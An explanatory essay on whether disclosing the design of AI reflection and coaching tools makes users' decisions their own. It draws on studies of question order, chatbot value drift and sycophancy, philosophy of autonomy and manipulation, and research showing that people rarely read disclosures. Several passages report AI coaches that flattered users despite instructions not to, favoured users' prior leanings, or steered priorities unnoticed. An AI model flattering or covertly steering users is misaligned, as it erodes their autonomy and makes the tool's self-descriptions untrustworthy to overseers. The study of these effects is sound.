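# Does telling people how a reflection tool was designed make its conclusions their own?

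## What is a reflection tool, and how can its design shape what people conclude?

A reflection tool is software that uses questions or exercises to help people work out what they value or what they should do. Older tools were forms and diaries with fixed prompts. Most new ones hold a conversation using a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. People use them when making decisions about jobs, relationships and moves, and the makers usually promise that the tool will ask questions and leave the answer to the user.

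Someone has to choose what a reflection tool asks, in what order, what it repeats back and when it stops. These steps make up the reflection procedure, and the person or firm that chooses them is the designer. For an AI tool, the designer also chooses the model's instructions and training. Through the procedure, a designer can influence a user's conclusion without recommending anything, and often without the user noticing. The usual remedy is disclosure, which means telling users how the designer built the procedure, what effects it has or whom it serves. Whether a conclusion then counts as the user's own depends partly on what it takes to be the author of a conclusion, and partly on what people do with the information.

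### From a sketch to working tools

Interest in such software predates language models. *Reflective Computing* (Akhtar, 2026) reviews 134 interactive systems from the past thirty years, starting from the philosopher John Dewey's account of reflection as a careful, sustained examination of a belief, its grounds and what follows from it. *Reflection Before Action* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of thinking "pre-decision reflection" when it comes before a significant life choice. It also reports that people thought their unaided reflections were deeper and broader than the researchers' coding suggested, which is one argument for offering help.

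*Design Sketches* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, describes an ambitious version of that help. One of its five proposals, "reflection scaffolding", is an AI coach meant to help people decide "in ways you'll endorse later". The user and coach agree on what kind of support the user wants. The user does most of the talking, while the coach does most of its thinking off-screen and offers a question or an observation when it guesses that one would help. Sometimes it mirrors back what it heard, and sometimes it pushes back. It draws on a "psychological map", a store of knowledge and hypotheses about the user that grows from the first session onwards and stays encrypted on the user's side. Forethought suggests that builders start with one type of decision, and its first example is whether to take a new job that would mean moving cities. It also warns of "fallen angels",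 similar tools that constrain or manipulate people's choices.

Parts of this already exist. Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecti-Mate*, built an agent for people facing a big life decision. The user first writes down everything that comes to mind. The program then sorts each thought into a category: internal (feelings and values), external (facts, constraints, other people), experiential (past experience) or other. For each category $k$ it computes a score

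$$S_k = B_k + \sum_i |E_i|$$

where $B_k$ is the number of thoughts in the category and $|E_i|$ is the number of elaborations the user attached to thought $i$. Someone who lists four feelings about a move and gives a reason for two of them scores 6 on the internal side. If the same person mentions the rent once and leaves it there, the external side scores 1. At each turn, with a probability that the designers set in advance, the agent asks a scripted question about the neglected category. Otherwise it asks a follow-up about a thought that the user has left thin. It gives no advice, and some participants found that frustrating.

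The researchers compared this agent with a plainer one that ran on the same language model and had the same goals, but worked from a written instruction and kept no scores. Both agents had instructions to ask neutral, non-leading questions that introduced no new viewpoints. Among 128 people, those who talked with the scoring agent used less analytical language (d = −0.51) and more emotional language (d = 0.35) than those who talked with the plain one. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, and a value of 0.2 is usually considered small. The researchers counted types of words and didn't ask anyone to reach a decision, so the study shows a difference in how people reflected, but not whether they would have chosen differently.

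A trial of an AI career coach bears more directly on what people conclude. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) examined all 17,930 conversation turns from the randomised trial. Participants spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o or in a static survey. The questions were nearly identical, but in the larger of the trial's two studies, people who had talked with the agent ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful than those who had taken the survey. They were also more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring more widely. The differences were small, and whether they count as harm depends on what one wants from career reflection.

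### Where the designer steers

Suppose that Mira has a job offer in another city and asks an AI coach whether to take it. The coach asks what she would lose by going, then what she would gain, and makes no recommendation. She declines the job. The coach's designer has tested both orders on similar people, assigned at random. Of the 100 people asked about losses first, 60 declined the job, compared with 40 of the 100 asked about gains first. Mira's answer may be an order-dependent conclusion, meaning one she would not have reached if the coach had asked the same questions in the other order, but we can't tell from these totals whether it is.

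These figures are made up, but psychologists have an explanation for why order would matter. Query theory holds that people often build a preference on the spot by asking themselves a series of questions. The early questions bring more to mind than the later ones, because what a person has already recalled interferes with recalling the rest. Composto, Duncan and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, pooled 27 papers on query theory. How experimenters described the options changed the order in which people considered them (d = 0.34). When experimenters manipulated that order directly, the effect of the description on choice fell from d = 0.92 to d = 0.39. None of this research tested AI coaching, but a coach that asks the questions also controls their order.

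The designer also influences which considerations come up. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) opens with a case much like Mira's, in which someone is offered a better-paid job elsewhere but has a partner who would rather stay. In the experiment, 200 American adults advised strangers on real dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been instructed to act as a thinking partner, advocate no values and recommend nothing. The others read a fixed text of AI-generated considerations. After the conversations, people's reported priorities had moved towards personal concerns such as achievement and away from social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations relative to the readers. The shift had almost disappeared by the next task, which is reassuring about people's long-term values, but it could still affect Mira because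 she makes her decision while the conversation is fresh.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found contrary evidence. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Across 30 decision problems and 1,500 participants, their chatbot was 29 percentage points likelier to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning, and it gave 63% more supporting than opposing arguments. Yet people who began with opposite leanings ended 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat, and the result was not detectably different for questions of taste and questions of fact. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learned real information from the chat and, on average, allowed for the flattery. So a slanted selection of arguments need not push people further toward the side it favors. The slant still had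 an effect, because the convergence shrank when the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic.

People can also be influenced by suggestions they reject. In *I followed what felt right, not what I was told*, Taheri, El Alaoui and colleagues (2026) had people practise a conversation with a simulated disabled character while an AI coach privately suggested what to say. Some coaches suggested prejudiced lines, which participants often rejected, and others suggested inclusive ones. Afterwards, the group with the prejudiced coach judged a set of everyday scenes more negatively overall than the group with the inclusive coach, and distinguished more sharply between offensive and harmless scenes. The type of coaching affected participants' judgments, but hardly in the direction the coach suggested.

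Mirroring is harder to spot, because the material comes from the user. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) studied the use of AI for reframing, a therapeutic technique of finding another way to see a situation. The AI wrote its reframings in the participant's own voice, and many participants experienced them as an extension of their own thinking rather than as advice. One had never consciously thought of her relationship in terms of its "benefits" until the AI used the word. If Mira tells her coach that her friends keep her steady and that her work has gone stale, the coach can repeat either remark and still quote her accurately.

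The same goes for the map of the user that a coach like Forethought's would rely on. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had an AI infer the values of 20 people from a month of chat messages. Its estimates agreed moderately with the participants' questionnaire answers, but it tended to overrate how much they cared about directing their own lives and underrate how much they cared about tradition. Thirteen of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. With a map skewed like that, Mira's coach would underestimate how attached she is to home, and she might well believe it.

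Designers use written instructions to set a tool's tone, with mixed success. *PerspectiveCoach* (Olson, Guzmán and Kunneman, 2026) describes a tool that helps software developers think through users' ethical complaints. The tool is instructed to be thoughtful, constructively critical and consistently supportive. The career agent was instructed not to flatter people, but it praised them in half of its turns. It was also instructed to challenge them gently, but it almost never did. Nepal and colleagues found no link between the praise and any outcome, so the flattery may have mattered less than feared in that setting.

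The way the agent closed each decision was associated with a worse outcome. The survey asked for each decision once, while the agent asked again when people hesitated, and the participants it pressed most ended with the most doubt. This is a correlation, and people who were already doubtful may have led the agent to press more. Other tools end differently. In Reflecti-Mate's study, users had to complete at least ten turns before they could leave. The AI reflector in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) gave everyone seven minutes. PerspectiveCoach has no fixed ending, and users judge from its feedback when they have finished. Akhtar reviewed 134 systems and found that 51 set the pace themselves rather than leaving it to the user, but he picked the systems as exemplars, so this is not a rate for the whole field. The stopping rule could determine what Mira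 concludes. A coach that stops as soon as she says she would rather stay will record a different conclusion from one that keeps going until she has changed her mind twice.

### Why the steering cannot simply come out

*Why This and Not That?* (2026) describes a modified Reflecti-Mate that gives the user some control. At certain moments the agent shows the user the pattern it sees in her thinking, asks what she makes of it and lets her pick what to explore next. It doesn't reveal its own preferred direction, and it shuffles the options, except that "End the conversation" always comes last. The user gets real control over the order of topics, but the designer still determines the menu, the categories behind it and when it appears. Giving the model few instructions does not prevent it from steering users either. The plain agent in the Reflecti-Mate study had only a general instruction to broaden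 and deepen reflection, and it drew people of every starting style towards analytical language.

If every procedure steers, perhaps one steers correctly, and a designer could measure the rest against it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined a much more ambitious version of this idea. On a popular view in metaethics (the study of what moral and other value claims amount to), you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value: you with full information, say, or after as much thinking as you like. Carlsmith sees a difficulty in that there are many ways to idealise a person. The procedure can't just read off a person's goals, because they aren't recorded in one place. Its output is supposed to determine what the person's values are, and that output may depend on the path the person takes. Someone who reads a certain book early on may end up caring about different things than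 if they had read it late, even if they eventually learn everything either way.

Full knowledge of the world does not single out the right path of reflection, in Carlsmith's view, because a person who knows every fact must still decide how much weight to give a principle against a gut feeling. The person's present views about how to reflect don't settle the matter either, since people are torn about those too, and treating them as final denies that anyone could be reflecting badly. Asking what the idealised self would prefer is circular, because one must already have chosen an idealisation in order to ask.

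A procedure can also cause people to approve of it. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the book may call it brainwashing, but after reading it will call it a better view of life. This complicates Forethought's aim of decisions that users will later endorse. Mira may come to be glad of her decision whether she stays or moves, so her later endorsement would count in favour of whichever coach she happened to get.

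Carlsmith is writing about limitless reflection, but the problem is worse in a twenty-minute conversation with a chatbot, because there is less time for the effects of the starting point to fade. He grants that different procedures might converge, and that even if they do not, they may agree on a good deal. Hardly any plausible version of a person, for example, ends up wanting to eat as many bricks as possible. So a designer cannot defend just any procedure by pointing out that none is neutral, and a coach that lies to Mira about rents in the new city is a bad coach. But the designer has no reason to say that either order of questions, losses first or gains first, is the one that brings out what Mira really wants. Choosing the order at random for each user would avoid favouring one answer across all users, but Mira would still get one order or the other.

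If some steering will remain whatever the designer does, the designer can at least tell Mira about it. Otherwise the order of the questions is a hidden influence, an effect on her thinking that she is unaware of and could not easily discover. Disclosure seems attractive because it takes little effort and leaves the tool unchanged, but it assumes that she can allow for an influence once she knows about it.

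### Five things a disclosure can state

People who call for disclosure often have different statements in mind. Mira's coach could make at least these five.

| What the disclosure states | A sample for Mira's coach |
|---|---|
| That she is talking to an AI | "You are talking to an AI, not a human coach." |
| Which way it leans | "People who use this coach tend to become more inclined to stay where they are." |
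| How it works | "I ask what you would lose before what you would gain, repeat back the points you stress, and stop once you state a decision." |
| Who profits | "Your present employer pays for this coach and saves money if you stay." |
| How often another design would have changed the answer | "Had I asked about gains first, at least 20 in 100 people would have answered differently." |

A designer can disclose that the coach is an AI, and who pays for it, without studying any conversations. Mira can't learn from either fact how the coach affected her thinking. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested banners for chatbots, the plainest of which read "This chatbot is AI, not human."

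Another of their banners added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". That describes a bias towards what the user already thinks, whereas the sample for Mira's coach describes a bias towards staying. One tool can have both, and a warning about flattery would not alert Mira to the bias towards staying. The designer may not know about the bias either. Rahman and colleagues did not write a direction into their instructions, and they found the drift towards personal concerns only because they had a comparison group.

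A description of a tool based on its instructions is accurate only if the tool follows them. If the makers of the career agent had copied its instructions into a notice for users, they would have wrongly described an agent that gently challenged people and did not flatter them. Nobody reading a single conversation could easily have caught the error, because a broken rule about manner leaves no visible trace. Olson and colleagues published PerspectiveCoach's full instructions, which is more than most makers do, but users cannot tell from instructions alone whether the tool follows them.

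Mira could learn how much an answer like hers depends on the procedure only from the statement about other designs. (The 20 in her sample is the gap between 60 and 40, and it is a minimum because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.) That statement also takes the most work to write truthfully. The designer has to run both versions on similar people, count their decisions, and choose which alternative to report, since the designer could have changed the coach's mirroring or stopping rule as easily as its order. The Reflecti-Mate study compared two versions of a tool and measured the language people used. The career trial compared an agent with a survey and measured commitment and doubt. Neither counted how many people would have decided differently, so neither provides the number that statement needs.

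## When is a conclusion reached with a tool the person's own?

Suppose Mira's coach makes all five statements, all of them true, and Mira still wants to decline the job. Whether that decision is her own depends on what makes a conclusion someone's own, and philosophers disagree about that.

Most of their work on the question is about autonomy, or self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements for autonomy into competency conditions, which cover abilities such as clear thinking and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which cover whether the desires and values a person acts on are her own. A person can lack autonomy in only one respect, like a smoker who runs the rest of his life well but can't control his smoking. Mira is a competent adult, so if she lacks autonomy here, it is because this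 one conclusion isn't authentically hers.

According to the entry, any plausible notion of basic autonomy also has to count most adults as autonomous, which limits how strict an account can be. If a conclusion stopped being a person's own whenever someone else had shaped it, hardly anyone would own a conclusion they reached after talking to a friend.

### Standing behind a desire

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) argues that people make an attitude their own by identifying with it. They can step back from their desires, accepting some and treating others as intruders. He imagines a loving father who suddenly notices a desire to kill his son. The desire is real, but it revolts the father, and he concludes that the father doesn't want to kill his son at all. Frankfurt considers a person's will free when she is moved by the desire she wants to be moved by.

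In Frankfurt's view, it does not matter where a desire came from. He thinks people take responsibility for a trait by identifying with it now, whatever caused it, and that a free will consists in an inner harmony that even blind chance could produce. Aristotle, by contrast, thought people answer for their characters because they helped to form them.

So if Mira wholeheartedly wants to be someone who stays near her friends, that wish is hers, whether she got it from her grandmother, a novel or a coach that asked about losses first. Disclosure therefore makes very little difference to whether the wish is hers. Telling her where it came from can't make it more hers if she already stands behind it. If she is torn, the information might settle her one way or the other, but so might other things, such as a night's sleep. Disclosure could also make the wish no longer hers, by giving her a reason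 to disown it after she had accepted it.

Frankfurt's view explains why people don't stop loving something when they learn that their love began by accident, but it makes authorship too easy to attain. He says that people identify with their attitudes by default, that they rarely notice themselves doing it, and that weary resignation is enough. A coach could therefore give its users authorship just by getting them to stop questioning their attitudes. The outside causes that he describes as compatible with a free will are "indifferent to our interests and wishes". Mira's employer is not indifferent, but that makes no difference on Frankfurt's view, because authorship depends only on how her desires fit together at present.

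The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a problem with the word "identify". If identifying with a desire means admitting that it is part of oneself, an addict can identify with a craving. If it means approving of the desire, people don't identify with many traits that are plainly theirs. Mira might know that she is timid, and decide accordingly, without approving of her timidity.

### Knowing how it arose

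Christman argues in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that a person's autonomy depends partly on her history. He imagines a devoted revolutionary who discovers that she supports the cause only because kidnappers once tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disavow the cause on learning this, her autonomy is in question, however wholehearted she has been. In his view, a person is autonomous with respect to a trait if she would not feel deeply alienated from it when she reflected on how it developed. Alienation here is stronger than regret. She would experience the trait as an outside force constricting her, and would want to reject it and resist its effects.

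Christman asks what a person thinks of a trait given its history, so she can deplore the history and still keep the trait. For example, she may consider her upbringing too strict and still accept how she turned out. In an earlier version of his test, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (2020), Christman asked whether the person resisted the desire's development when she attended to it, or would have resisted if she had attended to it.

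The two versions can give different answers about Mira. She might think that a coach should not start with losses, and might have objected if she had noticed at the time, yet still find on reflection that she cares most about the friends she would leave behind. Her wish to stay would then be autonomous under the later version but not under the earlier one. The later version seems better, because people often find out what matters to them in ways they would have objected to at the time.

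The test is hypothetical, so Mira's conclusion is hers if she would not disown it on learning its history, even if nobody ever tells her that history. Disclosure can actually test this, but only if it tells her the history of her own conclusion. Most of the five statements don't. The description of the coach's steps comes closer, but she would most want to know whether the order made the difference in her case, and the designer's totals can't show that. She might be comfortable with a chance that the order decided the matter, yet feel alienated from her decision if she knew that it had.

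Christman also requires an ability to change. An unwilling addict who sees his life with perfect clarity is still not autonomous, because he can't get rid of the craving he rejects. Disclosure might put Mira in a similar position. She could learn about the order, resent it, and still feel the pull of everything she would lose. She would then know that the conclusion isn't hers but be unable to change it.

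Running the test can also cause harm. Christman describes someone who tells her longtime partner at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her commitment to the relationship. Even if she has decided she is more committed than ever, the announcement may shake them both. Christman thinks something similar can happen within one mind. A disclosure prompts Mira to reopen a decision she has just made, and it could unsettle a conclusion that was hers all along. Any doubt she feels afterwards is therefore only weak evidence that the conclusion came from the coach.

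### Authorising a procedure

Medical ethics has a more practical version of the problem, because doctors need to know when a patient's agreement counts. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), the bioethicist Ruth Faden and the philosopher Tom Beauchamp describe informed consent as autonomous authorisation. The patient intentionally authorises someone to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others, both of which come in degrees. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish this from consent that merely satisfies the rules of a hospital or a court, since a patient can validly sign a form she hasn't understood. They considered also requiring reflective endorsement, roughly in Frankfurt's manner, but decided against it because it would disqualify too many ordinary choices.

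These conditions could apply to two of Mira's choices: agreeing to use the coach and later declining the job. Consent in medicine is mostly about choices of the first kind, such as authorising a surgeon to remove a gallbladder. Nobody asks whether the result of that operation is the patient's own work, but people do ask this about a judgement, which is what the coach's result is. Suppose Mira had instead gone to a hypnotist, knowing fully what he would do, and come out convinced that she should stay. Her consent might make it permissible for him to hypnotise her, but it would not make the conviction her own conclusion. So we have to apply the three conditions to her decision about the job as well.

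She declines intentionally, and disclosure can help her understand what shaped the decision if she reads it and takes it in. Faden and Beauchamp don't consider disclosure essential even for understanding, since a person may already know the facts. Whether she is free from control is a separate question. They place influences on a scale, where coercion always controls a person, persuasion by reasons never does, and manipulation falls in between, depending on how easily that particular person can resist it.

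Now suppose the coach tells her that it asks about losses first, and then does so. If query theory is right, this order will still keep her from thinking of some of the gains. Because the disclosure tells her about the influence without changing it, it helps meet the condition of understanding but not the condition of control.

There are exceptions, because some influences control people only through their ignorance. If the coach had lied about rents in the new city, correcting the lie would end its control over her. She might also use what she has learned to resist, for example by writing her own list of gains before the coach begins. In that case, the list reduces the control. Whether people can resist in this way is a separate question from whether they know there is something to resist.

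### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Some philosophers think that knowledge and control are hard to separate. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. When someone persuades us with reasons, or coerces us by taking away our other acceptable options, we usually know what is happening. A manipulator instead interferes with how we make up our minds, so that we act for reasons we can't recognise. This disrupts our self-authorship, which is why people feel played when they discover it.

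They argue that discovery makes a difference because "that knowledge becomes a regular part of their decision-making process". People are subject to countless influences but don't feel constantly manipulated, because they can usually understand those influences and allow for them. If that is right, disclosure seems to be what Mira needs. She could treat the order of the questions like a salesman's commission, as one more thing to weigh.

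But Susser and colleagues do not think a notice is enough. To neutralise manipulation, the target would have to understand who is behind it, what strategies they are using and why. A notice cannot include everything that matters without overwhelming the reader. By this standard, telling Mira that she is talking to an AI achieves nothing. Telling her that her employer pays for it and saves money if she stays would explain who is behind it and why. She would also need at least a description of the order of the questions, which is part of the strategy.

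In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) count an influence as manipulation only if someone means to hide it. Nobody intended the drift towards personal concerns that Rahman and colleagues found in conversations with chatbots, so by that definition it was not manipulation, although users could hardly have noticed it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also hold that a person can be manipulated into a decision she would have made anyway, because the harm is to her decision-making. Mira might therefore have a complaint against a designer who secretly chose the order to keep her in her job, even if she would have declined after either order. Her conclusion might also depend on the order without anyone having manipulated her.

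Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can happen in plain view. In one case, which he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who thinks New York is dangerous repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there. She feels guilty and cancels her trip. In another, from Moti Gorin, a man competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and doesn't hide his aim.

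The case closest to Mira's is Klenk's example of Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, Zaire sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She recognises the marketing, knows that the motive is profit and does her best to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. She knows roughly who is influencing her, how and why, which is what Susser and colleagues say a person needs to know. If the advertisers have still manipulated her, even a complete disclosure might not help Mira.

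Klenk also objects that, on the hidden-influence view, an influence stops being manipulation once its target notices it. A car salesman might play on a buyer's pride by asking her to imagine what her colleagues would think of the car. If she sees through him, the view implies that he hasn't manipulated her. Klenk thinks that whether someone manipulates should depend on what he does, not on whether his target notices. The view also suggests that victims who could have noticed are partly at fault. People who accept it may be tempted to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators, much as a designer might publish a notice and leave users to protect themselves.

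In his own account, manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a means without caring whether it reveals to her any reasons she has for doing so. To judge the notifications of a meditation app, for example, one asks whether its designers would have sent them even if they revealed no reason to meditate. By Klenk's definition the designers are manipulating if the answer is yes. (In the article he has it as "no", which looks like a slip.)

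Whether the designer of Mira's coach is manipulating her also depends on why the coach puts losses first. It is manipulation if the designer chose that order because the employer saves money when people stay, and would have chosen it even if it showed her nothing important. Publishing the order doesn't change that. If the designer chose it because people tend to overlook what they would lose by leaving, it isn't manipulation, even if Mira never hears about the order.

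In their longer article, Susser and colleagues imagine friends who parade fine martinis in front of a woman who shouldn't drink. If she truly can't resist, her friends have coerced her. If she can resist but drinks anyway, she has acted for a bad reason. Susser and colleagues think the choice was her own either way, because she knew what was going on, and they treat the guilt trip and the drinking colleague the same way. In a contrasting case, her friends secretly fill her social media with articles about alcohol and weight gain. She stays sober, which she agrees is better, but Susser and colleagues say those friends have manipulated her.

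The argument works less well for Zaire. The advertisements don't remove any of her options, so it is strange to call them coercion. They may not give her even a bad reason, since seeing baby clothes every day can keep a thought in her mind without supporting it. If query theory is right, the order of questions works similarly, because it changes which considerations come to mind, and a person can't weigh a consideration she hasn't recalled.

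Their position is stronger in the salesman case. Klenk acknowledges that defenders of the hidden-influence view could define manipulation as attempted hidden influence, but says Susser and colleagues explicitly reject this. Their wording is less clear-cut than he suggests. In the shorter article, they call the attempt to be covert central to manipulation, and add that the manipulator succeeds only if the target remains unaware. In the longer one, they distinguish manipulation, which requires success, from "manipulative practices", which are strategies one should expect to manipulate people.

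They compare this with lying and deceiving. A liar whom nobody believes has still lied, although he has deceived no one. Likewise, the salesman has used a manipulative practice that failed. We can blame him without blaming buyers who fall for it, and regulators can forbid the practice. Klenk has some sympathy for separating manipulative conduct from its effect on the target, but he argues that the hidden-influence view was supposed to be about the conduct. Even so, the distinction greatly weakens his example.

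A defender might also say that the influence on Zaire is still partly hidden, because she knows that advertisers are targeting her but may not know that last night's advertisement caused this morning's doubt. But Susser and colleagues set a lower bar elsewhere, in reply to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He had asked how much of an influence must be in the open before it stops being hidden, and whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. They answer that a rough understanding is enough. Smokers can tell that the warnings are meant to put them off, through information and disgust. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the warnings to move people from smoking to drinking.

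If the view requires only a rough understanding, Zaire has it and the advertisements influence her anyway. If it requires her to know how each advertisement affects her at each moment, she does not know enough, but no notice from Mira's coach could provide that much detail either. Zaire's case makes it doubtful that any level of understanding is both possible to give through disclosure and enough to make a conclusion the person's own.

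Klenk's account doesn't settle whether Mira's conclusion is hers either. His test is better suited to judging the designer than the conclusion, because it defines what manipulators do. He says that a full theory would also need an account of being manipulated. A careless designer may happen to choose questions that bring out what Mira cares about, and a conscientious one may unknowingly bias thousands of people. By his definition, a good deal of parenting and selling is manipulative too, which he accepts because he doesn't assume that manipulation is always wrong.

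### When the procedure produces its own approval

For both Frankfurt and Christman, whether a conclusion is Mira's own depends largely on what she herself would accept. Suppose the coach tells her that it put the losses first, and she says she doesn't mind because she is a cautious person and a cautious person should start there. But she may think of herself as cautious this evening because she has just spent twenty minutes on what she could lose, in which case the procedure helped produce her approval of it.

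This is a special case of an old objection to theories like Frankfurt's. If a desire is authentic only when the person endorses it, that endorsement seems to need its own endorsement, and so on without end. A judgement about one's desires also isn't always more authentic than the desires themselves. Christman's example is Thomas Hardy's Jude, a married and devout man who persuades himself that he feels only friendship for his cousin Sue, although his fits of jealousy are a better guide to his feelings.

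Frankfurt at first held that a person could stop the series by committing herself decisively to a desire. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that this is arbitrary because it merely forbids the next question, as Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. Frankfurt conceded that his account had been "terribly obscure". He later compared the commitment to settling on an answer after checking a sum repeatedly, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, the general idea is that stopping is not arbitrary if the person judges that further reflection would confirm her decision.

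That is reasonable for sums, as long as the method of checking is sound. Someone who repeats a calculation on the same faulty calculator will get the same wrong total each time. If Mira keeps reflecting with the same coach, she may well confirm her decision, but that gives the decision little support, because further reflection can support it only if there was a real chance that she would change her mind.

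Christman tries to block the regress by requiring that nothing prevents normal self-awareness while the person reflects. He mentions drugs, torture, and schooling that leaves people hardly able to raise questions, and describes such factors as ones that "guarantee that the self-appraisal in question has a particular result". A coach whose order changes the answers of 20 people in 100 does not guarantee a result, so the condition rules out the kidnappers but not the coach. Christman grants that the condition will need refining, but no one could meet a version that ruled out every bias, since he also grants that all of us reflect in distorted ways.

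The philosopher Gerald Dworkin answers that critical reflection must be free of manipulation, coercion and unacceptable conditioning, a view the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. Anyone who accepts this answer has to define those terms, and for a reflection tool that means first settling the dispute about hidden influence.

Mira could avoid the circle by giving her approval beforehand, when the coach has had no chance to affect her. But she would be approving the designer's description of a conversation that a language model hasn't generated yet, and the description may be wrong, as it would have been for the career agent that ignored its instructions not to flatter. She would also be judging without whatever the conversation might teach her. Carlsmith's altruist seems wise to refuse to read the novel that turns people into egoists, but someone with a narrow upbringing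 could use the same reasoning to refuse a book that would have widened her sympathies.

Approval beforehand is also fully independent of the coach only before the first conversation. If the coach remembers its users, as Forethought's would, Mira's approval of the tenth conversation may have been influenced by the previous nine.

If she gives her approval afterwards, she knows what the conversation was like, but it has already affected her. A designer could measure part of this effect by randomly assigning people to start with losses, use the other order, or not use the coach, and then asking them all whether starting with losses is fair. Suppose that 85% of the first group approve, compared with 55% of those who have not used the coach (these figures, like those for the two orders, are made up). Going through the procedure would then have raised approval of it by 30 percentage points. The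 first group might still be right, since its members may have learned from experience that starting with losses is useful, but their approval would no longer be independent support for the coach.

Waiting would help if the effects fade, as they did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. But by next week Mira will have turned down the job, and she'll have a motive to be glad she did.

The remaining possibility is for someone else to judge. A friend who hasn't used the coach might point out that Mira has never called herself cautious before. That is useful evidence, but the friend's judgment was also shaped by a history, and it would be odd if someone else's verdict determined which of Mira's conclusions were her own. In *The Autonomous Life*, Garnett defines a person as autonomous to the extent that it is difficult for others to subject her to their wills. This definition avoids the regress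 because it doesn't depend on anyone's endorsement. Mira's autonomy would depend on matters such as how easily the designer could have led her to the opposite answer and whether she has other people to consult. Disclosure would help only to the extent that it made her harder to steer.

This standard has difficulties too. Garnett describes autonomy over a whole life, but a person who is generally hard to steer can still be steered once. An accidental tilt may determine where Mira lives without subjecting her to anybody's will. And she must use judgement the coach may already have affected to decide between this standard and Christman's.

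Frankfurt thinks everyone is in this situation, because a person who tried to suspend all her convictions could not begin to work out what to care about. If he is right, no approval is free of earlier influences, and a theory that required such approval would leave nobody with any conclusions of their own. A theory can still reasonably make the weaker demand that Mira's approval not come from the same source as her conclusion. Her caution may come from her parents, who had no stake in whether she took this job. If she approved of the procedure before she used it, and still approves after going through the questions in the other order and talking to people the designer did not choose, then the designer supplied few of the causes of her approval. A disclosure can identify the influence she needs some distance from, but it can't give her that distance by itself, since the designer wrote the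 disclosure too.

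## Do people read and understand what they are told about a procedure?

Mira has to notice a disclosure, understand it and see that it applies to her own conversation before it can alert her to an influence on her thinking. People can fail at each step. If half of a coach's users read a notice, half of those readers understood it, and half of those who understood it applied it to themselves, the notice would inform one user in eight. Faden and Beauchamp think valid consent takes substantial understanding, so they could count as validly consenting only that eighth, plus anyone who already knew. Most of the evidence on these steps comes from software licences and medical trials.

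### Noticing

Hardly anyone opens the terms of the software they buy. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement. Their earlier working paper, which covers 66 companies, used browsing records from American households that had agreed to install tracking software. The sites let people buy without opening the licence. In 120,545 visits to software retailers, visitors opened a licence 55 times, counting any view of at least a second. Half of those views lasted 29 seconds or less, though the average licence ran to 2,277 words, which takes eight to ten minutes to read.

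Some legal scholars had hoped that a few careful readers could force sellers to offer everyone decent terms, even if most buyers didn't read them. Bakos and colleagues estimated, on rough assumptions about costs, that about 20% of buyers would have to read the licence for this to work, some 200 times the share who did. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler found that making the licence more prominent had little effect on how many people read it. The few who did read it were just as likely to buy when the terms were one-sided.

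People may skip licences because they expect nothing surprising in them. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) invented a social network called NameDrop, put surprising clauses in its terms of service, and asked 543 undergraduates to join. The privacy policy takes about half an hour to read, but 74% of the students skipped it and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it. They could not skip the terms of service, which take about 16 minutes to read, but they spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Of the students, 98% missed these clauses and 93% agreed to the terms.

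A few slow readers raised the students' average reading times, but their median was 14 seconds per document, according to *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022), which repeats the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. Older people tend to say that they worry about privacy and read policies, but 77.6% of this group skipped the privacy policy, and 83.4% accepted terms that would have required them to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ". The participants thought they were reviewing a site before its launch and could delete the account afterwards, so they had less reason to be careful than someone signing up to a real service.

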